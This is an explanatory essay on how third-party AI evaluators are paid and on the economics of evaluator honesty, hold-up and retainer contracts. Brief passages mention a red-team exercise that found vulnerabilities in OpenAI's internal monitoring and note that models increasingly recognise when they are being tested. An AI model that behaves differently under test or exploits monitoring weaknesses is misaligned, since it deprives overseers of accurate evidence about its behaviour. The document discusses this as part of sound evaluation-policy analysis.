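# Paying third-party AI evaluators when buyers and evaluators are few

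## What is bought, who sells it and who pays

In a third-party AI evaluation, an organisation outside the company that built an AI model tests the model, or examines how the company manages its risks. Developers use the findings when deciding whether to release a model and with what restrictions. They summarise some of the findings in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. The practice has been largely voluntary. Interest rose sharply in September 2026, when executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. Who should pay these evaluators remains an open question, according to CNBC (2026).

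In most evaluations, the evaluator gives the model a set of questions or tasks and judges from its responses what it can do or how it tends to behave. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's Astra model in this way before its public release. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five. SecureBio narrowed its test to fit, but then got four days, according to its own disclosure, which NPR reported.

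### Testing a model and auditing a company

SecureBio's work concerned one model, but an audit concerns the company around it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. They want auditors to look at information security, the company's internal use of its own models and how it makes safety decisions, because a tester who examines one component can draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. A model might pass every test while the company guards it poorly against theft, or runs a more capable version internally with weak monitoring.

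Audits in this full sense do not yet exist, according to the same paper, though some recent work comes close. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, has reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports since October 2025. METR's *Updates* (2026) also describe a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Most outside evaluators, however, have never worked with a developer's live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), so buyers have mostly bought model tests so far.

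The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sorts outside evaluation work by purpose. An evaluator may confirm the developer's own tests, challenge its claims with different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. A developer that hires a biologist to fill a gap in its team is buying something for its own use and can tell whether the help was any good. But when an evaluator confirms or challenges the developer's claims, customers, governments and the public need the results at least as much as the developer does, and they usually don't pay for them.

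### Quality and volume

A buyer wants both quality and volume. A good report is accurate, rests on enough effort to find the problems that exist, and states bad news plainly. Volume means enough evaluations, across enough models and risks, in time for the decisions they should inform. A thorough report that arrives a month after the model's release adds nothing to volume so defined.

Evaluations compete for the same few people and days. Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, Dave Kasten of the nonprofit Palisade Research told NPR. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers said they had days where they once had weeks, and shared a single connection to the model with other testers, so they soon hit a usage cap. Harder tests also cost more to build. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a cybersecurity test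 built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Judging the quality of evaluations is much harder than counting them, even with the report in hand. An evaluator who looks for a dangerous capability for two days and finds nothing may report the same conclusion as one who looks for a month and finds nothing. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem in penetration testing, where companies hire experts to attack their computer systems. An easy break-in proves a weakness, but a failed attempt does not show that a better attacker would also have failed.

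The natural way to check an evaluation is to repeat it. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a faithful repeat may require a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts, the scoring rules, and people who understand both AI and the risk in question. If the model is unreleased, only the developer can supply a near-identical version. Frontier models' answers also vary from one run to the next, so a mismatch between two evaluators' results does not by itself show that either was careless or dishonest.

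Outside readers know even less. *Audit Cards* (2025), which drew on 25 earlier works, lists what a reader needs to interpret an evaluation: the auditor's identity and resources, the scope and method, how the parties protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. System cards often omit much of this. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside testing without naming the testers, and that most contracts are confidential and individually negotiated. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a developer softened or withheld an unwelcome finding.

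Some uncertainty would remain even with full disclosure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting, and models are getting better at recognising tests. The evaluator may not know how good its own report is. The developer is probably the best judge, because it can compare the report with its internal results, but it also has the most to lose from bad news. A government or foundation has less reason to hope for a clean report but is also less able to judge the report's quality.

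### The market in numbers

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping study, gives a rough picture of supply. It traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations behind them and to those organisations' funders. Developers' own evaluations made up 68%, leaving about 166 from outside, or a little over two per system card. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is significantly more concentrated than it would be if allocated by chance.

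These figures cover only what developers, evaluators and funders chose to disclose. Outside testing looks less common than it is when developers don't mention it, and evaluators look more independent than they are when they keep developers' payments private. Counting evaluations also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as weeks of expert probing. The study is good evidence that the visible market is small and repetitive, but weak evidence about how much careful work evaluators do.

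The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate given to NPR by Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verification bodies. Far fewer specialise in frontier models. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as private examples, and the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as government ones. METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. A dozen organisations of that size would employ fewer than 600 people, which suggests, very roughly, a specialised workforce in the hundreds.

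METR's output gives some idea of how much such a staff can do. METR's list of updates and its *Featured Research* together show ten assessments of developers' models, practices or incidents between January and early November 2026. Only two summarized tests of a named model before its release (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5). METR's staff also do research, so they could complete more assessments if they did only commissioned work. Closer access takes more people. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices in October 2026 with access close to an employee's. Placing a team of that size at each of the six companies that signed the White House document would take 36 people, more than two thirds of METR's full-time staff.

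Funding for evaluators is growing quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the commitments may be spread over several years. CNBC reported that Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how models perform on industry tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Accenture, a consulting firm with far more staff than any specialist evaluator, has entered the field through its AI business, Faculty. Whether such newcomers ease the shortage depends on the work, because testing a model on office tasks does not qualify a company to judge whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

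More money does not immediately produce more evaluators. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes, who founded METR, called hiring excellent researchers and engineers its central constraint and said that the pay at AI companies made fundraising part of the problem. Requiring evaluators to be independent narrows the pool further. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

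### Who could pay, and in what form

In the developer-pays model, the evaluated company chooses and pays its evaluator. Writers on other industries call this "auditee pays" or "issuer pays". Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, although Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two already run a joint business group. Anthropic has said it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

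Governments can test models with their own staff, as the UK AI Security Institute does, or hire others. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under EU law, has a technical assistance contract with METR. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes these two routes from grants to outside organisations and development by the AI companies themselves. The paper is about who writes the tests, but a different organisation may run them, so a single evaluation can have several sellers and several payers.

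Philanthropy pays for much of the rest. Donations fund METR, which takes no money from AI companies. Its supporters include foundations, individuals, pooled donor funds and the UK AI Security Institute, itself an evaluator. Sometimes a donor pays for work that a government will use. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donors' money, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force to evaluate manipulation by AI models for the European AI Office. The public body then gets the results without paying for them, but has less say over the terms than a paying client would.

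Customers and insurers could also buy evaluations, because both bear losses when a model fails. Brundage and colleagues think insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, and cite a proposed underwriting standard that works this way. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, so that no company would pay an evaluator directly for a report.

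Payment can be a fee for each evaluation, a grant, or a retainer that keeps staff available whether or not anyone orders a test. Part of it may come only after the report has been checked. Prices are mostly private. Epoch AI, a research group, says on its *Support us* page that it aims to charge at least what industry consultants charge for paid partnerships, so that it does not accidentally subsidise its partners.

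Payment in kind is payment in something other than money, such as computing credits, model access, equity or publicity. It usually takes the form of free tokens, the units of text by which companies measure and bill the use of their models. Long tests use many of them. An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies can therefore still have something to lose. NPR reported that METR has disclosed that its free usage and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies.

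### Few buyers, few sellers, or few of both

A market is thin when it has so few buyers or sellers that losing one partner matters and no competitive price exists. If there are many evaluators and few developers, developers can replace any evaluator, so evaluators have a reason to please them. If there are many developers and few evaluators, the evaluators can choose their clients and raise their prices, some developers have to wait, and no evaluator is free to give a second opinion. When there are few of both, they bargain over price and terms without a going rate to refer to, and they expect to deal with each other again.

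Frontier AI evaluation has few buyers and few evaluators, and the shortage of buyers alone makes ordinary independence rules hard to meet. In other fields, according to Brundage and colleagues, a client typically counts as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An evaluator whose fees came equally from six developers would get nearly 17% from each, exceeding both limits. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, or evaluators with other lines of business.

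People in the field report that evaluators have very little leverage, although their scarcity should give them some. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' good side because access is voluntary. The most likely explanation is that evaluators lose more when talks fail. Without access to the model, an evaluator has little to sell, while the developer can test the model itself and release it on schedule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from OpenAI's safety framework in which the company promised outside evaluation of certain models only "when available and feasible". A legal duty to hire an auditor, such as the annual one in Illinois' SB 315, would make it harder for developers to refuse and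 give evaluators more leverage, but it would also send more work to the same few organisations.

Anyone about to pay for evaluation in this market therefore needs answers to questions that a count of organisations and grants cannot settle:

- Do evaluators report more bad news when someone other than the developer pays them, and how much more?
- Does a fee well above cost make an evaluator careful, because it has a good position to protect, or does it make the evaluator eager to keep the client?
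- Does it help to hold back part of the fee until someone has checked the report, when the checks are themselves unreliable?
- Do free credits and access bend an evaluator's judgement as cash does?
- How much extra evaluation does extra money buy within a year or two, and how much of it merely raises the pay of people already in the field?

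## Theory: when a paid evaluator gains by telling the truth

An evaluator that finds something dangerous in a model has to decide how plainly to report it. When the developer pays, the company that would dislike the report also decides whether to hire the evaluator again. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in company auditing and credit rating. Their usual answer is that a good reputation is worth money, so a paid assessor won't risk it for one client. Whether this holds depends on how many other clients the assessor has, how likely a false report is to be exposed, and how the other clients respond if it is.

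### Reputation as a source of honesty

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a seller will keep a promise of quality that no court enforces. They assume that sellers care only about money. Buyers cannot see quality before they buy, but afterwards they freely tell each other about it, so a seller that cheats once loses every future customer who wants good quality. This loss keeps the seller honest only if it earns a rent on its sales and the present value of its future rents exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Under perfect competition the price just covers costs, so the seller has no rents to lose and always cheats. Buyers expect this and pay only for the lowest quality.

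A price well above cost solves the problem in their model. A higher price also makes cheating more profitable, because the cheat collects it on goods that cost less to make, but the loss of future rents normally grows faster than that gain. At an interest rate of 5%, a high enough price works unless a cheating seller can increase its output by more than 20 times what it would otherwise sell. Carl Shapiro's 1983 model has a similar premium for a different reason. A new seller has to offer good quality at a low price until buyers learn about it, and the later premium repays that early loss.

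The premium has to be larger when buyers take longer to discover poor quality. No premium is large enough if everybody knows when the seller will stop trading. The seller has no future sales to lose in its last period, so buyers won't pay for quality then. That makes the period before it the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. An uncertain end date avoids this problem. An evaluator funded by a single grant that it doesn't expect to renew, or one whose staff plan to leave soon, has a weaker reason to protect its reputation.

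Buyers in Klein and Leffler's model also suffer from poor quality themselves, whereas a developer may benefit from a lenient evaluation. The developer has a reason to stop using a lenient evaluator only if the developer's customers, regulators or insurers stop believing the evaluator's reports.

### DeAngelo's two papers on auditors

Company auditors have the same problem, since the company whose accounts they check usually pays them. In *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, DeAngelo (1981) argues that because getting to know a client is costly, an auditor can do the work more cheaply than a newcomer after the first year. It can then charge more than its costs without losing the client. Firms bidding for a new client foresee these later profits and set their first-year fee below cost to win the work, a practice called low balling.

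DeAngelo argues that a client can pressure its auditor by threatening the rents the auditor expects in later years, which come from the auditor's cost advantage. Regulators worried instead about first-year discounts, believing that an auditor who had taken a loss would go easy on the client to earn it back. But the auditor has already spent that money by the time it finds something wrong, and nothing it reports will bring it back. On this argument, a rule against low first-year fees would leave the client's threat in place.

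DeAngelo's other 1981 paper, *Auditor size and audit quality*, explains why the threat may fail. It defines audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. An auditor that hides a breach to please one client risks losing the rents from all its other clients if the truth comes out. A large firm has more to lose than a small one, so DeAngelo expected large firms to be more independent.

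Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, raised several objections, including that nobody had yet shown that auditing had a significant learning curve, on which the argument rests. They also found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a breach very vague. This second objection applies directly to AI, because a long client list may make an evaluator more willing to publish a bad result but does not make it better at getting one out of a model. The learning curve seems a safer assumption for AI evaluators than for auditors, since a new evaluator has to arrange access and learn how a developer's systems work.

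### Why more raters can make ratings worse

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will not repay, and the company issuing the debt usually pays for the grade. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, critics accused the agencies of being deliberately lax about complex products built from mortgages. The agencies replied that laxity would have been too dangerous for their reputations. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) modelled that defence formally and found that it holds only if an agency gets a large enough part of its income from something other than rating complex products. Once those products bring in most of its income, an agency does better to rate them laxly and accept some damage to its reputation. They therefore proposed a "platform-pays" model, in which the issuer no longer chooses and pays the agency.

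Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro added competition in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012). In their model, an issuer can look at several agencies' ratings and buy only the most favourable, and some investors take ratings at face value. Competition can leave investors worse off than a monopoly would, because a second agency lets the issuer seek a better rating elsewhere. Agencies also inflate ratings more in good times, when more investors are trusting and fewer failures expose bad ratings.

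Shopping for ratings makes published ratings less reliable even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose that each evaluator has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and that their mistakes are independent. A developer with a dangerous model that hires one evaluator has a 20% chance of a false clearance. If it hires several and publishes only the most favorable report, the chance rises to 36% with two evaluators and 67% with five.

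Cole and Cooley are more optimistic in *Rating Agencies*. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound regardless of who pays. But they too find a distortion, because buyers don't have to reveal the ratings they buy. Requiring disclosure of every evaluation a developer commissions would therefore help under either view.

McLennan and Park (2003), in *The Market for Liars*, found another way that greater numbers can undermine honesty, this time among auditors. In their model, a client in bad financial shape can offer its auditor a bribe for a clean report. If the client later fails, an investigation reveals the truth, and an auditor who lied has to leave the industry. Reputable auditors charge higher fees, and they refuse a bribe as long as it is smaller than the value of their future fees multiplied by the chance of discovery. But as the share of reputable auditors grows, the extra fee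 they can charge eventually shrinks. Beyond a certain share they would start to take bribes, so honesty depends on a barrier that keeps newcomers out.

That barrier is extreme in the model, because a new auditor can never earn a good reputation however often it refuses a bribe. AI evaluation is different, since its best-known specialists were founded only a few years ago. The shopping problem is more serious for AI. Developers can't shop widely today because too few evaluators can test for the gravest risks, but a developer can already leave an unwelcome result out of its system card if the contract allows. Training more evaluators without changing who controls publication would give developers more results to choose from.

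### A condition for telling the truth

DeAngelo's argument fits into a short formula. What follows is an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience.

Suppose an evaluator has n developers as clients and expects the same future rent from each. It finds a serious problem in one client's model. A favourable report would raise the chance that this client renews by d. With probability p, someone exposes a false report, and all the other n − 1 clients then leave. Call the present value of one client's future rent V. A false report gains the evaluator dV on average and costs it p(n − 1)V. Since V is on both sides it cancels, and truth pays if

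p(n − 1) ≥ d.

If d is 0.5 (a favourable report might raise the chance of renewal from 50% to 100%, for example) and p is 0.1, then n − 1 must be at least 5, so the evaluator needs at least six clients.

Suppose each client brings a rent of $200,000 a year from next year on, and the evaluator values a dollar next year at 90 cents today (a discount factor of 0.9). One client's future rent is then worth $200,000 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or $1.8 million, today.

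| Clients | Expected gain from a false report | Expected loss from a false report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.9 million | $0.18 million |
| 6 | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| 10 | $0.9 million | $1.62 million |

An evaluator with two clients does far better by lying, while one with ten does better by telling the truth. If exposure also drove away the client that got the favourable report, five clients would be enough to make telling the truth the better choice, instead of six. Nobody has measured p or d for AI evaluators, so the formula is much more useful for comparing terms than for deciding how many clients a real evaluator should have.

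Clients are rarely equal in size. With the same values of p and d, an evaluator gains by telling the truth about a client as long as that client provides no more than a sixth (about 17%) of its total rent. Other professions use slightly stricter limits of 10% and 15% of fees. A 15% limit would be enough if the chance of exposure were about 9%, and a 10% limit if it were about 6%. An evaluator that earned equal rent from all six developers who signed the White House document would only just meet the condition, and would fail it if it lost any one of them.

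Income from other work discourages false reports only if the evaluator could lose it by being caught. An evaluator might earn most of its money testing office software for customers who neither know nor care about its frontier work. It would look independent by the usual measure, but those customers would add nothing to the penalty for a false report. Clients that the evaluator expects to win later do add to the penalty. If the evaluator with two clients in the earlier example expects eight more in five years' time, its expected loss from a false report rises from $0.18 million to about $1.03 million, which makes telling the truth more profitable than lying.

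Dividing the same developers among more evaluators makes the condition harder to meet. If six developers each use one evaluator and are split equally between two evaluators, each evaluator has three clients and p must be 0.25. With three evaluators, each has two clients and p must be 0.5. Developers would also find it easier to switch, which would probably raise d. However, evaluators who examine the same model can expose each other's false reports, so it is safer to have several evaluators test each developer's models than to divide the developers among them.

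### What a higher fee changes

A higher fee alone does not affect whether this condition holds, because it raises the gain from lying and the loss from lying in the same proportion. If the rent doubles to $400,000 a year, the evaluator with two clients gains $1.8 million by lying and loses $0.36 million, so the gain is still five times the loss.

Klein and Leffler came to a different result because their seller cheats to save on costs, and that saving stays much the same when the price rises. Evaluators face this temptation too. Suppose an evaluator could secretly skip $300,000 worth of testing, again with a 10% chance of exposure, and would lose both its clients if exposed. At a yearly rent of $100,000 per client, its expected loss would be $180,000, so it would skip the tests. At $200,000, the expected loss would be $360,000, so it would do them. A higher fee can therefore make an evaluator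 more thorough without making it more willing to report bad news. Even this effect may be weak in practice, since skipped tests are hard to detect.

In McLennan and Park's model, higher future fees also make an auditor harder to bribe, because what a client will pay for a false report depends on what the report is worth to the client. The worst case is the one in the formula, where the client offers only more of the same well-paid work.

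A fee by itself is therefore hard to interpret. *Abnormal Audit Fees and Audit Quality* describes the same ambiguity in company auditing. Researchers generally assume that an unusually high fee gives an auditor a reason to tolerate manipulated earnings, but an unusually low fee may mean that the auditor did little work or that the client had more bargaining power.

### Terms that do help

A buyer can lower d by taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer. If a public body or a pooled fund assigns evaluators, they lose less by displeasing the developer. With d at 0.1, two clients are enough even when p is only 0.1. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses a similar idea to grade auditors of AI agents from 0 to 3 by who controls them. A separate organisation paid by the company it audits, the usual arrangement for outside audits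 of algorithms, gets a 2. A 3 requires that someone other than the audited company appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have access rights it can enforce. Whoever assigns the work must also be willing to drop an evaluator for a false report, because otherwise assignment removes the penalty for false reports as well as the temptation to write them.

A fixed term postpones the reward for leniency. If the client has already committed to three more years, it can only offer the rents after that, and the expected gain from a false report falls from $0.9 million to about $0.66 million. But if all the other clients have also committed for three years and cannot leave after a false report is exposed, the penalty shrinks in the same proportion and the term has no net deterrent effect. The contracts therefore need a clause that lets clients leave early when a report turns out to be false.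 A single term without renewal reduces d to zero for that client, but the client can't use what the evaluator has learned about the company once the term ends.

Back-checks raise p. Suppose a back-check catches a false report 60% of the time, and other people expose 10% of false reports anyway. An evaluator with four clients then prefers to tell the truth if the buyer checks one report in eight. If the evaluator has only two clients, the buyer would have to check about three in four. Back-checks and a broad client base can partly substitute for each other, so a market with few developers needs more checking.

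Checks that sometimes discredit honest reports weaken the incentive to tell the truth. If a check would discredit an honest report 5% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, only the five-point difference deters lying, and the evaluator needs eleven clients instead of six. This is a real danger with AI models, because their answers vary from run to run. A second evaluator may also miss what the first one missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that if AI auditors built on the same model have a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, any number of them is worth at most two independent ones. The second evaluator should therefore use different methods and, where possible, different tools.

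Checks can also make honest reports more valuable to their readers. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019) found that investors responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after public inspection of auditors began.

When an evaluator has few other clients, the natural remedy is a penalty that doesn't depend on them, such as damages, the loss of a licence, or a holdback or bond. With two clients and a 10% chance of exposure, the extra penalty would have to be $7.2 million, or 36 times the yearly rent from one client. Few specialist evaluators could pay that, and a penalty larger than an evaluator's assets deters it no more than losing all of them would. Raising the chance of exposure to 30% would cut the required penalty to $1.2 million. Here a higher fee raises the required penalty, because it increases the reward for leniency.

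Company auditors have faced penalties on this scale. The six largest American accounting firms spent more than $1 billion on judgments, settlements and legal defence in 1993, according to Antle, Griffin and colleagues in *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence* (1997). They wrote it for the accountants' professional body, which had an interest in showing that auditors already had enough reason to stay independent. MacLeod, who surveyed the economics of contracts that courts cannot fully enforce, concluded that the threat of lost business is not in general the most efficient way to secure quality, and that performance pay and better law would do more in many situations.

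### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that the other clients leave when someone exposes a false report. If only half of them leave, the evaluator needs eleven clients, and if none leave, no number is enough. Some developers might even prefer an evaluator known for leniency. *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (2015) models a rating agency with two reputations, a public one among investors for honesty and a private one among issuers for leniency. The private reputation is most valuable when a few issuers keep coming back, as developers do in AI evaluation.

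Out of self-interest, rival developers may still refuse to hire a lenient evaluator. A discredited evaluator's report wouldn't help their own sales, and they gain nothing from helping a competitor pass its tests. Their refusal depends on whether their customers and regulators check who did the evaluation, so this part of the penalty is much weaker when system cards don't name the testers.

Many clients want an honest report, and for them d is zero or negative. Antle and colleagues argue that honest clients want independent auditors because nobody would believe auditors who weren't independent. In McLennan and Park's model, companies that expect a good result pay more for a reputable auditor, and companies with worse prospects choose one they can bribe. A developer that wants candour when it signs the contract may still regret it when the result arrives a week before release, so it makes sense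 to settle publication rights and renewal terms before testing starts. Competition doesn't necessarily make auditors more lenient. *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* reports that the existing auditor's work tended to improve when other firms bid for the client.

The chance of exposure probably varies by client. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite studies in which auditors reported more cautiously when a client was large relative to their office, although dependence alone would predict the opposite. A likely reason is that a large client's failure attracts more scrutiny and lawsuits. The biggest AI developers' models also get the most outside attention, so a false report about one of them may be more likely to come out.

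Non-profit evaluators are supposed to care about more than money. Suppose that an evaluator with two clients dislikes lying enough to give up $0.5 million to avoid it. At a rent of $200,000 a year, a false report is worth $0.72 million on balance, so the evaluator lies. At half that rent, a false report is worth $0.36 million, so the evaluator tells the truth. A higher rent can therefore make an evaluator with principles but few clients less likely to be honest. Access to unreleased models can have the same effect as rent. A mission can also make honesty less likely if staff persuade themselves that softening one report is justified because it preserves their access to the company for the next one. Donors make honesty more likely if they would withdraw their support after a false report, since they then act as additional clients the evaluator could lose.

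An organisation's incentives can differ from those of its staff. *Going big, going small, strategies for researching audit quality* (Francis, 2022) treats people and teams, as well as firms, as sources of audit quality. An evaluator may have ten clients, while the person leading a test has worked with only one of them and hopes to be hired there. But researchers keep their reputations when they change jobs, and a public failure could damage theirs for longer than it damages the organisation's. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro) includes competition for analysts among the factors that change the value of a rating agency's reputation. This effect could be strong in AI evaluation, because developers and evaluators hire from the same small pool.

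Finally, the formula assumes that a false report is deliberate. An evaluator who wants to keep a client may sincerely judge an ambiguous result to be harmless, and the threat of punishment does little to deter someone who doesn't believe they are doing anything wrong. Back-checks can still correct the report afterwards, but assignment and non-renewable terms do more because they remove the evaluator's stake in the result before it reads the evidence.

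## Theory: buying enough evaluation from few sellers

An evaluator has to hire specialists long before it knows how much testing developers will order, and developers can mostly order as much or as little as they like. In September, for example, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. How many people an evaluator hires therefore depends on who pays if orders don't come, and on whether the two sides agree on a price before or after the hiring.

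### Pressure on price, from either side

Economists call it hold-up when one side spends money on a relationship before the price is settled and the other side uses that to get a better deal. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes how this happens with vaccines. A company pays for research and factories before it bargains with purchasers. It expects them to capture part of the return, so it builds too little capacity or never develops the vaccine.

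Suppose a team of evaluators costs $2 million a year in salaries, and each evaluation adds $50,000 in computing and other expenses. The only buyer is equally likely to order 5 or 20 evaluations a year, an average of 12.5, and each is worth $300,000 to it. After the added expenses, the team would produce about $3.1 million of value in an average year, which is more than its salaries, so it is worth hiring. But once the evaluator owes the salaries, it would rather accept any price above $50,000 than leave its staff idle. If the two sides split the difference between $50,000 and $300,000, the price is $175,000, and the evaluator recovers only about $1.56 million of the salaries in an average year. An evaluator that foresees this won't hire the team. If bargaining always gives it half the value of its work after expenses, it will hire only people whose work is worth at least twice their salaries.

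Hold-up matters less when an evaluator's staff can easily move to other work. Anthropic is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, and Accenture can presumably move those staff to other consulting projects. But a consulting firm's other projects may be for the same developers. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. That condition would exclude some of the firms best able to give idle evaluators other work.

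Small specialists are more exposed, especially if they prepare for work inside one developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, reports that Apollo had spent a couple of months taking steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator. Apollo announced a pilot with OpenAI seven weeks later. An evaluator that prepares before it has a signed contract has less bargaining power when it negotiates one.

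An evaluator that charges nothing can still face hold-up over access. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit lab will work at OpenAI for six weeks without payment, and OpenAI will cover the computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. By then Transluce will have committed its staff, so it will find it hard to walk away if OpenAI refuses.

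A sole qualified evaluator can put the same pressure on a developer. Suppose the law forbids a release without an outside report, each day's delay costs the developer $1 million, and any other evaluator would need 30 days to prepare. The evaluator could charge almost $30 million for a job that adds $50,000 to its costs. Evaluators rarely have this power while outside testing is voluntary. Where the law requires an outside certificate, as for many medical devices, manufacturers have struggled with a shortage of certifiers.

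Agreeing on a price before the evaluator hires staff, and before the developer has a release date, protects both. The evaluator knows what it will earn from its staff, and the developer knows what it will pay when it is in a hurry.

### Who pays for idle time

The agreed price can still leave one side with most of the risk. If the buyer pays only for the evaluations it orders, the evaluator must charge an average of $210,000 each to break even, because its expected yearly cost of $2.625 million is spread over an average of 12.5 evaluations. The buyer could instead pay a yearly retainer of $2 million plus $50,000 per evaluation. Both contracts cost the buyer the same on average, but the amounts differ in any given year.

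| | $210,000 per evaluation | $2 million retainer plus $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's bill for 5 evaluations | $1.05 million | $2.25 million |
| Buyer's bill for 20 evaluations | $4.2 million | $3 million |
| Evaluator's result with 5 | Loss of $1.2 million | Breaks even |
| Evaluator's result with 20 | Profit of $1.2 million | Breaks even |

The retainer removes the evaluator's risk. It also makes the buyer's bill more predictable, since the gap between a slow and a busy year shrinks from $3.15 million to $0.75 million. Most of the cost is salaries, which don't vary with orders, so a price per evaluation adds unnecessary risk for both sides. Small evaluators are poorly placed to bear that risk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes them as mostly nonprofits, which can't sell shares to cover a bad year. If paid per evaluation, a nonprofit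 would probably ask for more than $210,000 each or hire a smaller team.

A retainer also encourages the buyer to use the team. An evaluation worth $100,000 to the buyer is worth doing if staff are available, because it adds only $50,000 to costs. The buyer will order it under a retainer but not at a price of $210,000.

The main danger for the buyer is paying for a team that isn't available. An evaluator might promise the same people to two clients, or replace experienced staff with beginners. The contract should specify the skills and the number of working days the buyer is reserving, and let the buyer check both. If a developer pays the retainer, the evaluator has a large sum to lose at renewal, which is a reason for a public body or pooled fund to pay it instead.

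### Why payment per report buys volume

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Because a worker's attention is limited, rewarding one task draws effort away from the others. They give the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics argue would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

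Their model of a builder renovating a house shows how strong the effect can be. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and a job done without any care is worthless. The pay is αx + β, where x is measured performance, α is the bonus per unit of performance and β is a fixed fee. The builder is willing to work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus, and works longer only if paid for the extra hours.

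If α is zero, the builder works only as many hours as they are willing to and has no reason to prefer speed or care, so the homeowner can decide how to divide the hours between them. If α is positive, only the hours spent on speed earn money, so the builder puts no effort into care. If α is negative, the builder neglects speed instead. The best α is therefore zero, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

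A buyer can count reports but can't easily see how hard the evaluator looked for problems. Suppose a team has 1,000 working days a year and spends 50 on each of 20 evaluations. If it charges $210,000 per report and has $50,000 in expenses for each, every additional report earns it $160,000. With enough demand, the team could spend 25 days on each evaluation instead, complete 40 and earn $3.2 million more. Under the retainer, the 20 extra reports would earn it nothing, because the $50,000 paid for each only covers expenses. The buyer should reimburse actual spending rather than pay a flat $50,000, because the evaluator could keep whatever it saved from a flat payment by running fewer tests.

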